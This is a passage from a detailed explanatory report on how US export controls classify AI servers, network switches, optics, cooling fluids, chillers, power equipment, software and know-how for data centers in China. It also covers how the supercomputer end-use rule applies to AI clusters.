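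The United States adopted APP in 2006 to replace Composite Theoretical Performance, which counted calculations on short numbers. Cheap processors could by then do these calculations quickly, for video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) found that counting them overstated the scientific ability of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The old measure also rated clusters of cheap processors on a par with the specialized vector supercomputers that mattered most to national security. APP therefore excludes calculations on short numbers. AI models now run mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so APP is a poor guide to an AI server's performance. Total processing performance, the measure behind 3A090, includes calculations on these shorter numbers.

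The United States proposed the first limit, 0.75 WT, and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it. Wassenaar is a group of about 40 states that coordinate their lists of arms and dual-use goods. BIS chose the figure partly because of foreign availability, since Chinese clusters of off-the-shelf processors already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The limit was still 0.75 WT in 2008, had risen to 3.0 by 2013, and is now 70.

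The limit had to rise because ordinary processors kept improving. The two-processor server in the example would exceed the 2013 limit, and a single H200, with an APP of about 20, is far above it. If the limit had stayed at 3.0, exporters would need licenses or exceptions for the machines companies buy to run payroll and email. From 2006 to 2023, the limit doubled roughly every two and a half years.

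Each increase needs an international agreement and then a change in US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) implemented changes to the computer entry fourteen months after Wassenaar members agreed to them in December 2021. Under a 1997 defense law, the President must also report to Congress 60 days before raising the level for countries such as China. This requirement probably explains why BIS delayed the computer provisions in the 2023 rule and in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017), while most other changes took effect immediately. The conditions for one license exception in the software entry still use an earlier limit of 29 WT.

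A computer below the limit usually falls into 4A994, the lower tier. That entry begins at 0.0128 WT, so it includes practically every modern server. In 2006 it began at 0.00001 WT, about the performance of a 1980s Intel 386 processor. 4A994 carries only an anti-terrorism control, which does not require a license for China. Exporters of standard products seldom need to work out APP values or classifications themselves, since Intel and other manufacturers publish them.

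### The .z codes and the countries they cover

A server can fit several entries. The server with eight H200s exceeds 70 WT, contains an advanced chip and probably encrypts data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with this overlap by adding a paragraph z to nine existing entries. Paragraph z covers items that belong in the older entry and also meet the advanced-chip limits, so the chip control still applies to them. The H200 server is classified under 4A003.z.1.a, while the B300 server, whose APP is too low for 4A003.b, stays in 4A090.a. If encryption puts a server in one of the information-security entries, the code becomes 5A002.z or 5A992.z.

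The codes can confuse customers. A user of Intel's support forum asked what "5A992ZA1" meant on the product page for the company's GPU Max 1550. It appears to be Intel's way of writing 5A992.z.1, which covers products that combine mass-market encryption with a chip in the more powerful group. An Intel representative answered with links to two general pages on finding classifications.

The destinations that require a license changed in November 2026. Until then, the eCFR's *Regional stability* text required a license to export .a hardware to any country, a requirement left over from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. For .b hardware, it required one only for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, and it exempted close partners in those groups. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the license requirement for those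 three groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers in the five added countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must report the shipment. The rule also removed several license exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule but kept one for chip and server manufacturing.

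The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has confirmed that the separate requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies covers servers as well as chips. The older entries can also affect allied buyers, because computers in 4A003.b or 4A003.z.1 have an additional national-security control that applies to nearly every country. An exporter shipping H200 servers to Germany therefore has to find a license exception. The B300 server is better for AI but does not have this control.

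An exporter applying for a license to ship AI servers must state the shipment's total processing performance, the newer measure, and attach a purchase order, according to the filing rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. BIS generally limits the approved quantity to the number on the order.

### Links faster than 2 gigabytes per second

APP measures only a single server, so a limit on APP alone would not stop a buyer from joining many permitted computers into one large one. Paragraph 4A003.g addresses this by covering equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes per second in one direction.

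Network companies quote speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so the limit of 2 gigabytes per second equals 16 gigabits per second. A 400-gigabit port, common in AI clusters, carries 50 gigabytes per second, 25 times the limit. Even a 25-gigabit Ethernet port, which many ordinary data centers use, exceeds the limit at about 3.1 gigabytes per second. If speed were the only test, nearly every modern data-center switch would fall under 4A003.g.

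A note to the entry removes much of the equipment:

- *Internal connections.* The links on a circuit board or inside a server's chassis are outside the entry.
- *Passive equipment.* This exclusion covers plain copper cables and optical fiber, which carry a signal without processing it.
- *Network access controllers and communication channel controllers.* These are the assemblies that connect a computer to a network, so a typical network adapter is exempt at any speed.

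In rack-scale systems, it can be unclear whether a switch is internal or external to a computer. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, switches in separate trays connect the servers. These switches are internal if the whole rack is one computer, but they look like external equipment for combining performance if each server is a computer. The distinction has little effect on a complete rack, because its GPUs already make it subject to a license for China. It could matter for switch trays that a company ships separately, as spares or for assembly elsewhere.

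Standalone switches are harder to classify. InfiniBand, a network technology for supercomputers and AI clusters, seems to fit 4A003.g well, since its main purpose is to let many servers work as one. Some InfiniBand switches also do part of the computing. In *The tariff classification of a network switching device from China*, Customs and Border Protection describes a 648-port switch from Mellanox, now part of Nvidia, that can perform calculations on data as it passes through. Each port runs at 100 gigabits per second (12.5 gigabytes per second), six times the limit.

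But the same ruling placed the switch under the tariff heading for network apparatus. Tariff codes show how another agency understood the product, though they don't decide export classifications. Exporters can also draw on the phrase "specially designed." Equipment meets that standard if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the entry. The maker of an Ethernet switch can argue that the switch's speed serves storage, video and ordinary business traffic just as well as AI training.

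The choice of entry determines whether an exporter needs a license to sell a switch to a commercial buyer in China. Paragraph 4A003.g carries a national-security control under Column 2 of the country chart, which requires a license for China. License Exception GBS lets exporters ship such equipment to a broad group of friendlier countries, but not to China. The telecommunications entry for switches requires no license for a commercial buyer there. BIS could restrict AI switches without writing a new entry by announcing that they belong in 4A003.g, but it would first need to raise the speed limit to avoid restricting ordinary 25-gigabit networks as well.

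### Switches and optics as telecommunications equipment

A note at the start of the computer category requires exporters to check computers and related equipment that perform telecommunications or local-network functions against the telecommunications entries in Category 5, Part 1. Switches perform these functions, so the requirement applies to them regardless of what the maker concludes about 4A003.g.

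The stricter of these entries, 5A001, covers underwater communications, jammers, certain radio receivers and antennas, surveillance systems for internet traffic, equipment hardened against nuclear effects, and optical fiber strong enough to withstand unusual tension. An ordinary AI switch fits none of these categories, and the entry does not mention the speed of data-center switches.

Data-center network equipment falls under 5A991, a lower-tier entry whose thresholds were set when networks were much slower. The entry covers packet switches and routers with network access faster than 33 megabits per second, and a 400-gigabit port is about 12,000 times as fast. It covers optical modules because it includes transmission equipment faster than 45 megabits per second, equipment that uses a laser with a wavelength above 1,000 nanometers, and equipment that sends several wavelengths down one fiber.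 It also covers long single-mode fiber cables. 5A991 has only an anti-terrorism control, so none of these products needs a license for China on the basis of classification and destination alone.

The technology for making some optical network equipment is controlled more tightly than the equipment itself. ECCN 5E001 covers technology for developing or producing laser equipment that spaces wavelengths less than 100 gigahertz apart, and optical switching equipment that changes paths in under a millisecond. This technology is subject to a national-security control that applies to China, so an American company needs a license to teach a Chinese manufacturer how to make such equipment, though it can sell the equipment to a Chinese data center under 5A991. This arrangement makes sense if the government wants to slow the growth of Chinese suppliers while keeping American exports, but it does not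 limit what Chinese data centers can buy.

### Encryption

Many network products fall under stricter controls because they encrypt data. ECCN 5A002 covers equipment that can encrypt data for confidentiality with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. Modern standards use keys of at least 128 bits, so almost any product that encrypts its users' traffic exceeds the limit. The entry specifically lists networking equipment and computers. Products under 5A002 are subject to national-security and encryption controls, and exporting them to China requires a license unless an exception applies.

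The exclusions depend on what the encryption is for. A switch or router is exempt if its encryption follows published or commercial standards and serves only "operations, administration or maintenance", such as an administrator's encrypted login. A switch that encrypts the data passing between servers doesn't qualify. A general-purpose server is exempt if it uses standard encryption that is part of a qualifying processor or operating system, or that serves only to manage the machine. A product with dormant encryption qualifies only if the customer can't turn the encryption on without a secure activation process.

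Most commercial products in 5A002 can still go to China under License Exception ENC. Depending on the product, the exporter either classifies it and reports to BIS or first submits it to BIS for classification. Manufacturers' lists usually divide eligible products into "unrestricted" and "restricted." The restricted group includes some high-capacity network equipment, which requires a license for sale to many foreign government customers. ENC does not exempt a server from the advanced-chip controls, because the .z paragraph has its own license requirement.

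Products for the general public, such as retail laptops, can qualify for the mass-market entry, 5A992.c, which has only an anti-terrorism control. To qualify, a product must be available without restriction through ordinary sales channels, and users must be able to install it without much help. Vendors rarely sell large switches for AI clusters this way.

Software is classified in a similar way. The operating system of a 5A991 switch normally falls under 5D991, which requires no license for China. If it encrypts user traffic, it falls under 5D002 instead, where ENC is available. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) ended the duty to notify the government before posting encryption source code publicly, except for code that uses nonstandard methods.

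### A switch, an adapter and an optical module

Manufacturers' published classifications show how companies apply these entries. Omni-Path was Intel's network for supercomputers and a rival to InfiniBand. Intel's *Encryption Classification Report 5A992-5D992* (2018) lists a 48-port Omni-Path switch as 5A002U and gives the number of a BIS classification ruling. The U appears to mean "unrestricted" under ENC. Intel thus treated the switch as an encryption product, although its 100-gigabit-per-second ports were six times faster than the limit in 4A003.g. Under ENC, a commercial buyer in China could receive it without an individual license.

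The same reasoning applies to a current InfiniBand or Ethernet switch for AI. If the switch encrypts user traffic, it is probably classified under 5A002, and License Exception ENC normally removes the need for a license. If its encryption only protects management functions, it is classified under 5A991 and needs no exception. The exporter's main legal risk is that BIS could disagree about whether 4A003.g applies.

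Nvidia's ConnectX-7 adapter is an example of the second product. NVIDIA (2025) lists up to 400 gigabits per second of throughput and hardware encryption under three common standards for protecting network traffic. The adapter exclusion keeps it out of 4A003.g. Its encryption does much more than support management functions, so 5A002 is the natural classification, again with License Exception ENC available for most commercial buyers in China. A version without usable encryption would fall under 5A991.

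Optical modules are the simplest to classify. The *Export Product Classification Guide* from F5, a maker of network and security equipment, puts the company's optics and small pluggable modules in 5A991 and its cables in EAR99. The *Product Matrix by SKU* from Trellix, a security company, also assigns 5A991 to an optical kit with two 100-gigabit ports. Faster modules for AI clusters fit the same entry, which sets a minimum speed but no maximum. They need no license for export to an ordinary commercial buyer in China.

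| Item | Likely classification | License for an ordinary commercial buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200s | 4A003.z.1.a, or 5A002.z or 5A992.z because of encryption | Yes |
| Server with eight B300s | 4A090.a, or 5A002.z or 5A992.z because of encryption | Yes |
| Server with two ordinary processors | 4A994 | No |
| AI switch that encrypts user traffic | 5A002 | Usually not, under ENC |
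| AI switch with encryption only for management | 5A991 | No |
| Network adapter that encrypts user traffic | 5A002 | Usually not, under ENC |
| Optical module | 5A991 | No |
| Copper cable | EAR99 | No |

These answers can change if the buyer is on the Entity List, has military ties or is building a supercomputer. They also depend on the exact model, because a single encryption feature can move a switch from one entry to another. NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* page lets customers look up classifications by part number, but it offers the results "AS IS" and leaves customers responsible for complying with the law. An exporter who wants more certainty can ask BIS for a formal classification.

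## Cooling, power, software and construction know-how

The Commerce Control List names a few cooling products but keeps little cooling equipment out of Chinese data centers. One entry covers nearly every chiller large enough for an AI site and requires no license for China. Another requires a license for China but covers a group of liquids that most AI racks don't use. Most power equipment is EAR99. Software and technical knowledge usually need a license only if they help someone design or manufacture the servers.

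### Chillers above 29.3 kilowatts

ECCN 1B999.d covers "Freon and chilled water cooling systems" that can continuously remove at least 100,000 BTU of heat per hour, according to the eCFR. That is 29.3 kilowatts, about the capacity of two or three central air conditioners for American houses. The GB300 rack described earlier gives off about 120 kilowatts, four times the threshold, and a Vera Rubin rack gives off 227 kilowatts, almost eight times the threshold. Even Huawei's CloudMatrix, which spreads its heat over many racks, exceeds the threshold with an average of 35 kilowatts per rack. The cooling plant at Huawei's Horinger site has nearly 10,000 times the threshold capacity.

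However, 1B999 requires a license for only three countries: North Korea for anti-terrorism reasons, and Iraq and Pakistan for regional stability. Separate sanctions extend the license requirement to Russia, Belarus and embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. An ordinary commercial buyer in China can receive a chiller of any size without a license.

1B999 also covers particle accelerators and cells for producing fluorine, which enrichment plants need to turn uranium into a gas. This suggests that the entry is aimed at nuclear programs. Entries that apply to so few countries go back to 2000, when the United States eased its embargo on North Korea but kept a license requirement for certain industrial goods, as the Federal Register's *Easing of Export Restrictions on North Korea* (2000) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security added Pakistan to the countries covered in November 2024.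 It said that Pakistani organizations on the Entity List, and front companies acting for them, had sought goods that were then controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Restrictions on Exports to Pakistan Strengthened to Address Diversion Concerns* notes that such goods can help produce nuclear weapons.

BIS could add China to 1B999 in the same way. But the limit is so low that the rule would also cover chillers for hospitals, hotels and office towers. A higher limit would not help much, because a data center can install several smaller chillers in place of a large one. Chinese companies such as Gree and Midea also make their own large chillers.

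The wording also leaves out some cooling equipment. A cooling tower cools by evaporating water, without refrigeration, and a coolant distribution unit only moves heat from one liquid loop to another, so neither is clearly a "chilled water" system. A site that cools its racks with warm water may therefore have little equipment covered by 1B999.d, however much heat it removes.

### Fluorocarbon coolants

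The stricter cooling entry, 1C006.d, covers fluorocarbon fluids designed to cool electronics. These fluids barely conduct electricity, so an operator can submerge a running server in them. In single-phase immersion cooling, the fluid stays liquid and pumps carry it to a heat exchanger. In two-phase cooling, it boils on the hot chips, and the vapor condenses on a cold surface and drips back. The Cray-2, a supercomputer introduced in 1985, used fluorocarbon immersion, which may help explain why governments became interested in these fluids.

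A fluid falls under 1C006.d only if it meets all four criteria:

- *Composition.* At least 85 percent of its weight comes from listed chemical families: perfluoroalkanes, perfluorocycloalkanes, perfluoroalkylamines, and monomeric (single-unit) forms of perfluoroaliphatic ethers or perfluoropolyalkylether-triazines. "Perfluoro" means that fluorine has replaced all the hydrogen attached to carbon.
- *Density.* It weighs at least 1.5 grams per milliliter at 25 °C.
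- *Liquid state.* It is liquid at 0 °C.
- *Fluorine content.* Fluorine makes up at least 60 percent of its weight.

Perfluorohexane, for example, has six carbon atoms, each with an atomic weight of about 12, and fourteen fluorine atoms, each with an atomic weight of 19. Fluorine accounts for 266 of the molecule's total weight of 338, or 79 percent. The table applies the same test to other coolants.

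| Fluid | Listed family? | Density (g/ml) | Liquid at 0 °C? | Fluorine by weight | In 1C006.d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfluorohexane | Yes | 1.7 | Yes | 79% | Yes |
| Perfluorotributylamine | Yes | 1.9 | Yes | 76% | Yes |
| Novec 7300 (a hydrofluoroether) | No | 1.66 | Yes | 71% | No |
| Novec 7200 (a hydrofluoroether) | No | 1.43 | Yes | 65% | No |
| Novec 649 (a fluoroketone) | No | 1.6 | Yes | 72% | No |
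| Water with propylene glycol | No | About 1.0 | Yes | 0% | No |

The entry mainly covers the perfluorinated coolants that 3M, an American manufacturer, sold as Fluorinert. Wove's *Fluorinert FC-72 Electronics Cooler from Germany*, a tariff listing, describes FC-72 as a perfluorinated liquid for immersing servers. It boils at 56 °C, which also makes it suitable for two-phase cooling. 3M also marketed Novec 7300 for immersion cooling in data centers. Novec 7300 is dense enough and contains enough fluorine, but it also contains hydrogen, so it isn't in a listed family. The fluoroketone contains no hydrogen, but it isn't covered either because the entry doesn't mention ketones. A customer who can't get a listed fluid may therefore be able to use an unlisted substitute with similar properties.

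1C006.d has a national-security control under Column 2 of the country chart, which requires a license for China but not for close allies such as Germany and Japan. The fluids qualify for two license exceptions, LVS (for shipments worth up to $3,000) and GBS, but both apply only to a group of countries that excludes China, so a supplier needs an individual license to ship them to a Chinese data center. The Commerce Department moved the fluids to 1C006.d from a lower-tier entry in January 1998. A notice in the Federal Register (1999) then listed them as eligible for License Exception CIV, which allowed exports to civilian buyers in countries including China. BIS abolished that exception in 2020.

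The license requirement for fluorinated coolants has little effect on AI computing, because Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks use cold plates, usually with a mixture of water and propylene glycol. Many immersion systems use synthetic oils that contain no fluorine. The coolants' supply has also changed for reasons unrelated to export controls. In 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making its fluorinated chemicals by the end of 2025, which left room for other producers, some of them Chinese.

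### Pumps, heat exchangers and cold plates

Pumps and heat exchangers appear on the control list mainly because chemical-weapons plants need corrosion-resistant ones. ECCN 2B350 covers multiple-seal and sealless pumps with a maximum flow above 0.6 cubic meters per hour if the parts touching the liquid are made of certain materials, such as titanium, glass, fluoropolymers, or alloys rich in nickel and chromium. It also covers heat exchangers made of similar materials with a heat-transfer surface between 0.15 and 20 square meters. Exporting these items to China requires a license.

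A data-center pump easily exceeds the flow limit. To remove 120 kilowatts from a rack with water that warms by 10 °C, a pump must move

120 kW ÷ (4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) = 2.9 kg per second,

or about 10 cubic meters per hour, 17 times the limit. The materials are what normally keep it out of 2B350. Coolant loops mostly use stainless steel and copper, and type 316 stainless steel contains much less nickel and chromium than the entry requires. A data center cooled by seawater may need titanium heat exchangers, which would fall under 2B350 if their surface is within the limits. Large plate heat exchangers often have more than 20 square meters of surface, so the controlled unit can be the smaller one.

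Nuclear controls are narrower still, and the two entries below cover equipment that ordinary data centers have no use for. ECCN 1B230 covers airtight pumps for producing heavy water, which move a catalyst dissolved in liquid ammonia at pressures of at least 15 atmospheres. ECCN 1B231 covers refrigeration units that cool hydrogen or helium to −250 °C.

Many common pumps and pipes appear in a lower-tier entry, 2B999, which includes industrial pumps for use with motors of five horsepower or more, and valves, pipes and tanks made of common grades of stainless steel. The Pakistan rule also covered some of these goods, including, according to BIS, certain pumps and stainless or alloy pipes and valves. It covered 2A992 as well. Thompson Hine's *BIS Announces New Controls on Exports to Pakistan* (2024) quotes that entry's description of stainless and copper-nickel piping. The entry concerns wide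 pipes and valves for high pressures, while data-center cooling loops run at only a few atmospheres. Neither 2B999 nor 2A992 requires a license for China.

A cold plate that fits many kinds of equipment is usually EAR99. If a manufacturer shapes it for one server model, it may fall under 4A994, because that entry's heading includes "specially designed" parts for computers. That classification alone doesn't require a license for China. The plate doesn't fall under 4A090, the AI server entry, because it contains no advanced chip.

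### Power equipment and prefabricated modules

Transformers, switchgear, busbars and ordinary uninterruptible power supplies are normally EAR99. The list sets no performance limit for transformers, so one large enough for a gigawatt site has the same classification as one for a small factory. Control systems for the power industry are an exception, listed in 1B999.c, which applies to the same few countries as the chiller entry.

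A standard diesel generator is generally EAR99, although a portable one falls under 2A994. Neither classification requires a license for China. ECCN 2A290 covers generators, steam turbines and heat exchangers intended for nuclear plants, which do require a license for China. As more data centers sign contracts with nuclear plants, that entry could affect the power supplier, but not the data-center operator.

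Some direct-current power supplies are also listed for nuclear reasons, because they can power the magnets that separate uranium isotopes. A unit falls under 3A226 if it can produce at least 100 volts and 500 amperes for eight hours and hold its voltage or current steady to within 0.1 percent over that time. Nvidia plans to feed future racks with 800-volt direct current. A one-megawatt supply at that voltage delivers 1,250 amperes, which puts it well above both thresholds. Only the stability requirement keeps an ordinary data-center unit out of 3A226, so a manufacturer should check a unit's stability before shipping it to China.

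Backup batteries are below the controlled level. The stricter battery entry, 3A001.e, covers rechargeable cells that store more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram, while the lithium-ion cells in backup systems usually store less than 300. A note also exempts assembled batteries. The entry also doesn't cover the capacitors that smooth sudden changes in a rack's power use, because its limits for energy-storage capacitors start at 5,000 volts.

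Manufacturers sell data centers as prefabricated modules, often shipping containers with the cooling and power equipment already installed. No entry covers such a module as a product. A module without servers is generally EAR99, though 1B999.d may apply if it has a large chiller. A module with AI servers needs a license for China because of the servers. The EAR allow the normal parts of an assembled machine to be exported under the machine's classification, unless the exporter built them in to avoid a license.

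| Item | Likely classification | License for an ordinary commercial buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller of 29.3 kilowatts or more | 1B999.d | No |
| Perfluorinated coolant meeting the four criteria | 1C006.d | Yes |
| Industrial pump for a motor of five horsepower or more | 2B999 | No |
| Stainless-steel heat exchanger | EAR99 | No |
| Titanium heat exchanger, 0.15 to 20 square meters | 2B350 | Yes |
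| Cold plate | EAR99 or 4A994 | No |
| Transformer, switchgear or busbar | EAR99 | No |
| Diesel generator | EAR99, or 2A994 if portable | No |
| High-current, high-stability power supply | 3A226 | Yes |
| Backup battery | EAR99 | No |
| Prefabricated module without servers | EAR99 or 1B999.d | No |
| Prefabricated module with AI servers | The servers' entry | Yes |

### Software for making servers and for running them

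ECCN 4D090 covers software "specially designed" or modified for the development or production of the AI servers in 4A090, but not software for using them. The EAR define production to include integration, assembly, inspection and testing, so a program that a manufacturer writes to test finished AI racks at the factory could fall under 4D090. Software that assigns jobs to the same racks after installation would not.

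In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended a worldwide license requirement that had also applied to software for the more powerful servers. As Morrison Foerster explains, this software now needs a license for the same countries as the hardware.

A parallel entry for older machines, 4D001, mostly covers software for designing or making computers in 4A003. It also covers software for developing or producing any computer with an Adjusted Peak Performance above 24 WT, although the limit for the computer itself is 70 WT. If a 50 WT computer has no advanced chips, an American company can usually sell it to a commercial buyer in China without a license, but would need a license to send the software for designing it.

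Two widely used cluster-management programs, Slurm and Kubernetes, are open source, and the EAR generally don't apply to published code. Commercial programs can fall under 4D994, which covers software for using the ordinary computers in 4A994 and requires no license for China. If a program encrypts data, the encryption entries discussed earlier usually determine its classification.

The building-control software that runs the chillers, pumps, fans and backup power is usually EAR99, unless its encryption puts it in another entry. Software for the power-industry control systems in 1B999.c falls under 1D999. Some industrial controllers use operating systems that fall under 4D993 because they guarantee a response to an interrupt within 20 microseconds. Neither 1D999 nor 4D993 requires a license for China.

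Companies also offer these tools over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says BIS has long held that no export occurs when a foreign customer uses software on a US server without downloading it or receiving its code, a license key or controlled technology. An American company could therefore monitor a Chinese data center's cooling from a server in Virginia without exporting the program. The November 2026 rule narrows this policy for access to large amounts of computing power, but does not directly restrict software that monitors cooling.

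### When drawings and instructions need a license

In the EAR, "technology" means information for developing, producing or using an item, such as a blueprint, a manufacturing recipe or an engineer's spoken advice. Under the General Technology Note, a control on a product extends to the know-how behind it only if that know-how is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function described in the control entry.

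In the regulations' example, a product needs a license only if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with methods A, B and C, and 400 by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required", so a company can share the first three without the license that applies to the controlled product. Methods D and E remain controlled even if a customer plans to use them for a slower model.

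ECCN 4E001 applies this test to computers. The circuit-board design that lets eight advanced GPUs work together in one server is clearly controlled technology, and a Chinese company would need a license to receive it from the United States. A drawing of the server hall, however, shows floor loads, pipe routes, cable trays and circuit breakers, none of which gives a computer the features described in 4A090. Because no entry covers the building itself, most data-center drawings are EAR99.

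Published information is not subject to the EAR, and this includes the many rack layouts and cooling requirements that hardware vendors post on their public websites. A detailed design that a company keeps private is subject to the EAR even if it is classified as EAR99. An American engineer therefore generally needs a license to send private cooling drawings to Huawei, which is on the Entity List, but not to send them to an unlisted Chinese cloud company for an ordinary data center.

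4E001 covers "use" technology for computers in 4A003 but excludes it for those in 4A090, so operating instructions for the H200 server, which is in 4A003.z, are treated more strictly than those for the newer B300 server. In practice the difference is small, because BIS counts information as "use" technology only if it covers all six of these activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A normal user manual doesn't cover all six. License Exception TSU also generally allows a seller to provide the minimum information a customer needs to install, operate and repair lawfully exported equipment.

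As with optical network equipment, controls on know-how can be stricter than controls on the product. A Chinese data center can usually buy a power-generating gas turbine without a US license, but 9E003 restricts the technology for making the single-crystal blades inside some turbines. Likewise, 1E001 restricts the technology for producing the coolants in 1C006.d.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". In 2023 BIS exempted deemed exports from the license requirements specific to advanced chips and AI servers. Controls imposed for other reasons, such as the national-security control on technology for 4A003 computers, still apply, so a manufacturer that employs engineers from China has to check both sets of rules.

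### Support by US persons

An American can need a license even if no American product or information is involved. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts "support" by US persons. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Support includes shipping foreign-made goods, arranging the shipment, and performing any service that the person knows may assist a prohibited activity. Prohibited activities include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, certain missile work, and military intelligence in countries including China.

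Ordinary data-center engineering isn't on that list, so an American consultant may help a commercial cloud company in Shanghai design its cooling system without a license under this rule. But if the consultant knows the site will serve a Chinese military-intelligence agency, the same work needs a license, even if every pump and drawing comes from China. In May 2025 BIS warned that the restriction can also cover support for training AI models for weapons or military intelligence. Sanctions further restrict US services to Russia.

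The rule is stricter for chip factories. If a Chinese factory makes advanced chips, a US person needs a license to ship, help ship or service foreign-made items that the person knows the factory will use to develop or produce chips. An American technician employed by a Chinese contractor may therefore need a license to repair a Japanese machine at such a factory, but not to repair a Japanese chiller at a commercial data center. BIS exempts most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or close partner countries.

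### Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan also restricted exports to Huawei in June 2025, and press coverage linked the decision to construction know-how. On June 10 its International Trade Administration added 601 organizations to its list of buyers of strategic high-tech goods. They included Huawei, SMIC (China's leading chipmaker) and several of their subsidiaries. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) reports that the update brought the total to 10,844 organizations and individuals, and that officials drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries.

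In its official explanation, the trade administration said it wanted to "combat arms proliferation and address other national security concerns", in the translation published by American Bazaar, and told manufacturers to check their transactions. It did not mention construction. The claim about construction came from a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), which said the listing would probably cut off, at least in part, the two companies' access to Taiwanese technology, materials and equipment for building plants. These plants were chip factories, not data centers; the report recalled Bloomberg's 2023 finding that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build a network of them in southern China.

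Accounts also differ on how much the listing covers. The Taipei Times says Taiwanese companies need approval to ship anything to a listed buyer. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), which summarizes the official statement, says they need a permit for controlled items. The difference matters because Taiwan is a major supplier of cooling and power equipment. A Taiwanese company selling Huawei an ordinary pump for a data center would need approval under the Taipei Times's account, but under MLex's it would need a permit only if the pump were a controlled item.

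## Controls triggered by the use, the buyer or the country

American chillers, optical modules, copper cables and steel racks can go to most commercial data centers in China without a license. Any of them can still need a license because of what the buyer is building, who the buyer is, or where the buyer is.

| American item | Unlisted cloud company in China | Supercomputer in China, owner unlisted | Advanced chip factory in China | Buyer on the Entity List for all items | Buyer in Russia |
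|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server (4A994) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optical module (5A991) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chiller (1B999) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steel rack (EAR99) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the customs code |

The entries in the chip-factory column apply when the item helps to develop or make chips. The rule in the supercomputer column leaves out most of the equipment around the computers, even though it was written for large computing sites.

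### How large a supercomputer is

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the supercomputer rule for China in October 2022. It added Macau in January 2023 and the rest of Country Group D:5 later that year. An exporter needs a license for certain items if it knows they will help someone develop, build, install, operate, maintain or repair a supercomputer in any of these places.

BIS's definitions set the limit at a theoretical peak speed of 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops. BIS explains the volume using a rack position of 4 by 4 feet and a height of 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet, so the space holds 400 positions on 6,400 square feet of floor. The space may include adjacent stories of the same building and empty floor between the racks.

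Few machines were that fast in 2022. Fewer than ten systems on the public Top500 ranking had a peak above 100 petaflops. AI processors have since made the limit easy to reach. An Nvidia H200 performs up to 67 teraflops at 64 bits, so the number needed is

100,000 teraflops ÷ 67 teraflops = 1,493 GPUs, or 187 servers of eight.

The B300 has almost no 64-bit performance but reaches about 75 teraflops at 32 bits, so about 2,667 of them meet the 32-bit limit. The table assumes an air-cooled rack can handle up to 30 kilowatts, which allows four servers with the older A100, or two with the H200 or B300. The liquid-cooled racks hold 64 GPUs, or 72 for the B300.

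| GPU | Speed that counts (teraflops) | GPUs needed | Air-cooled racks | Liquid-cooled racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 at 64 bits | 5,129 | 161 | 81 |
| H200 | 67 at 64 bits | 1,493 | 94 | 24 |
| B300 | About 75 at 32 bits | About 2,667 | 167 | 38 |

All of these clusters fit easily into 400 rack positions, even with air cooling. The 187 H200 servers would draw about 2 megawatts, while the AI data centers in Epoch AI's count average about 160 megawatts. Almost any site in China that trains large models on recent Nvidia chips is therefore a supercomputer under the rule.

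Density made more difference with older chips. With one A100 server in each of the 400 positions, the space holds 3,200 GPUs and 62 petaflops, well under the limit. With two servers in each position, it holds 125 petaflops and qualifies. An operator could in principle spread out an H200 cluster to stay under the limit, but each server would need more than 34 square feet of floor. That would require a much larger hall, longer cables, and optical links in place of copper. Liquid cooling makes a cluster smaller but seldom changes whether it qualifies.

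### Ordinary data centers

An ordinary cloud data center can also reach 100 petaflops. The two-processor server in the earlier example has a 64-bit peak of 10.24 teraflops, so 9,766 of them reach the limit. Spread over 400 rack positions, that is about 25 servers per rack, which is dense but achievable with air cooling.

Whether such a hall counts as a supercomputer depends on the word "system," which the EAR define as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function." Thousands of servers that each host a different company's website don't obviously do that. A note to the supercomputer definition describes a typical machine as having thousands of "closely coupled compute cores." When a company asked in 2023 what this meant, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the cores usually work in parallel in one location over a fast interconnect "such as Infiniband or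 Ethernet." It added that the note only describes typical machines and imposes no further requirement. Computers linked over long distances through the internet fall outside the definition.

That answer is less helpful than it seems, because nearly every data center uses Ethernet. Another company complained that the threshold was easy to hit and that the rule could stop the sale of a laptop for use with a supercomputer. BIS disagreed and pointed back to the numbers in the threshold. It has not published a general exemption for commercial data centers. A cloud operator's best argument is that its servers run separate jobs, but that argument weakens once it offers customers a large cluster for a single job.

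### Which goods the supercomputer rule covers

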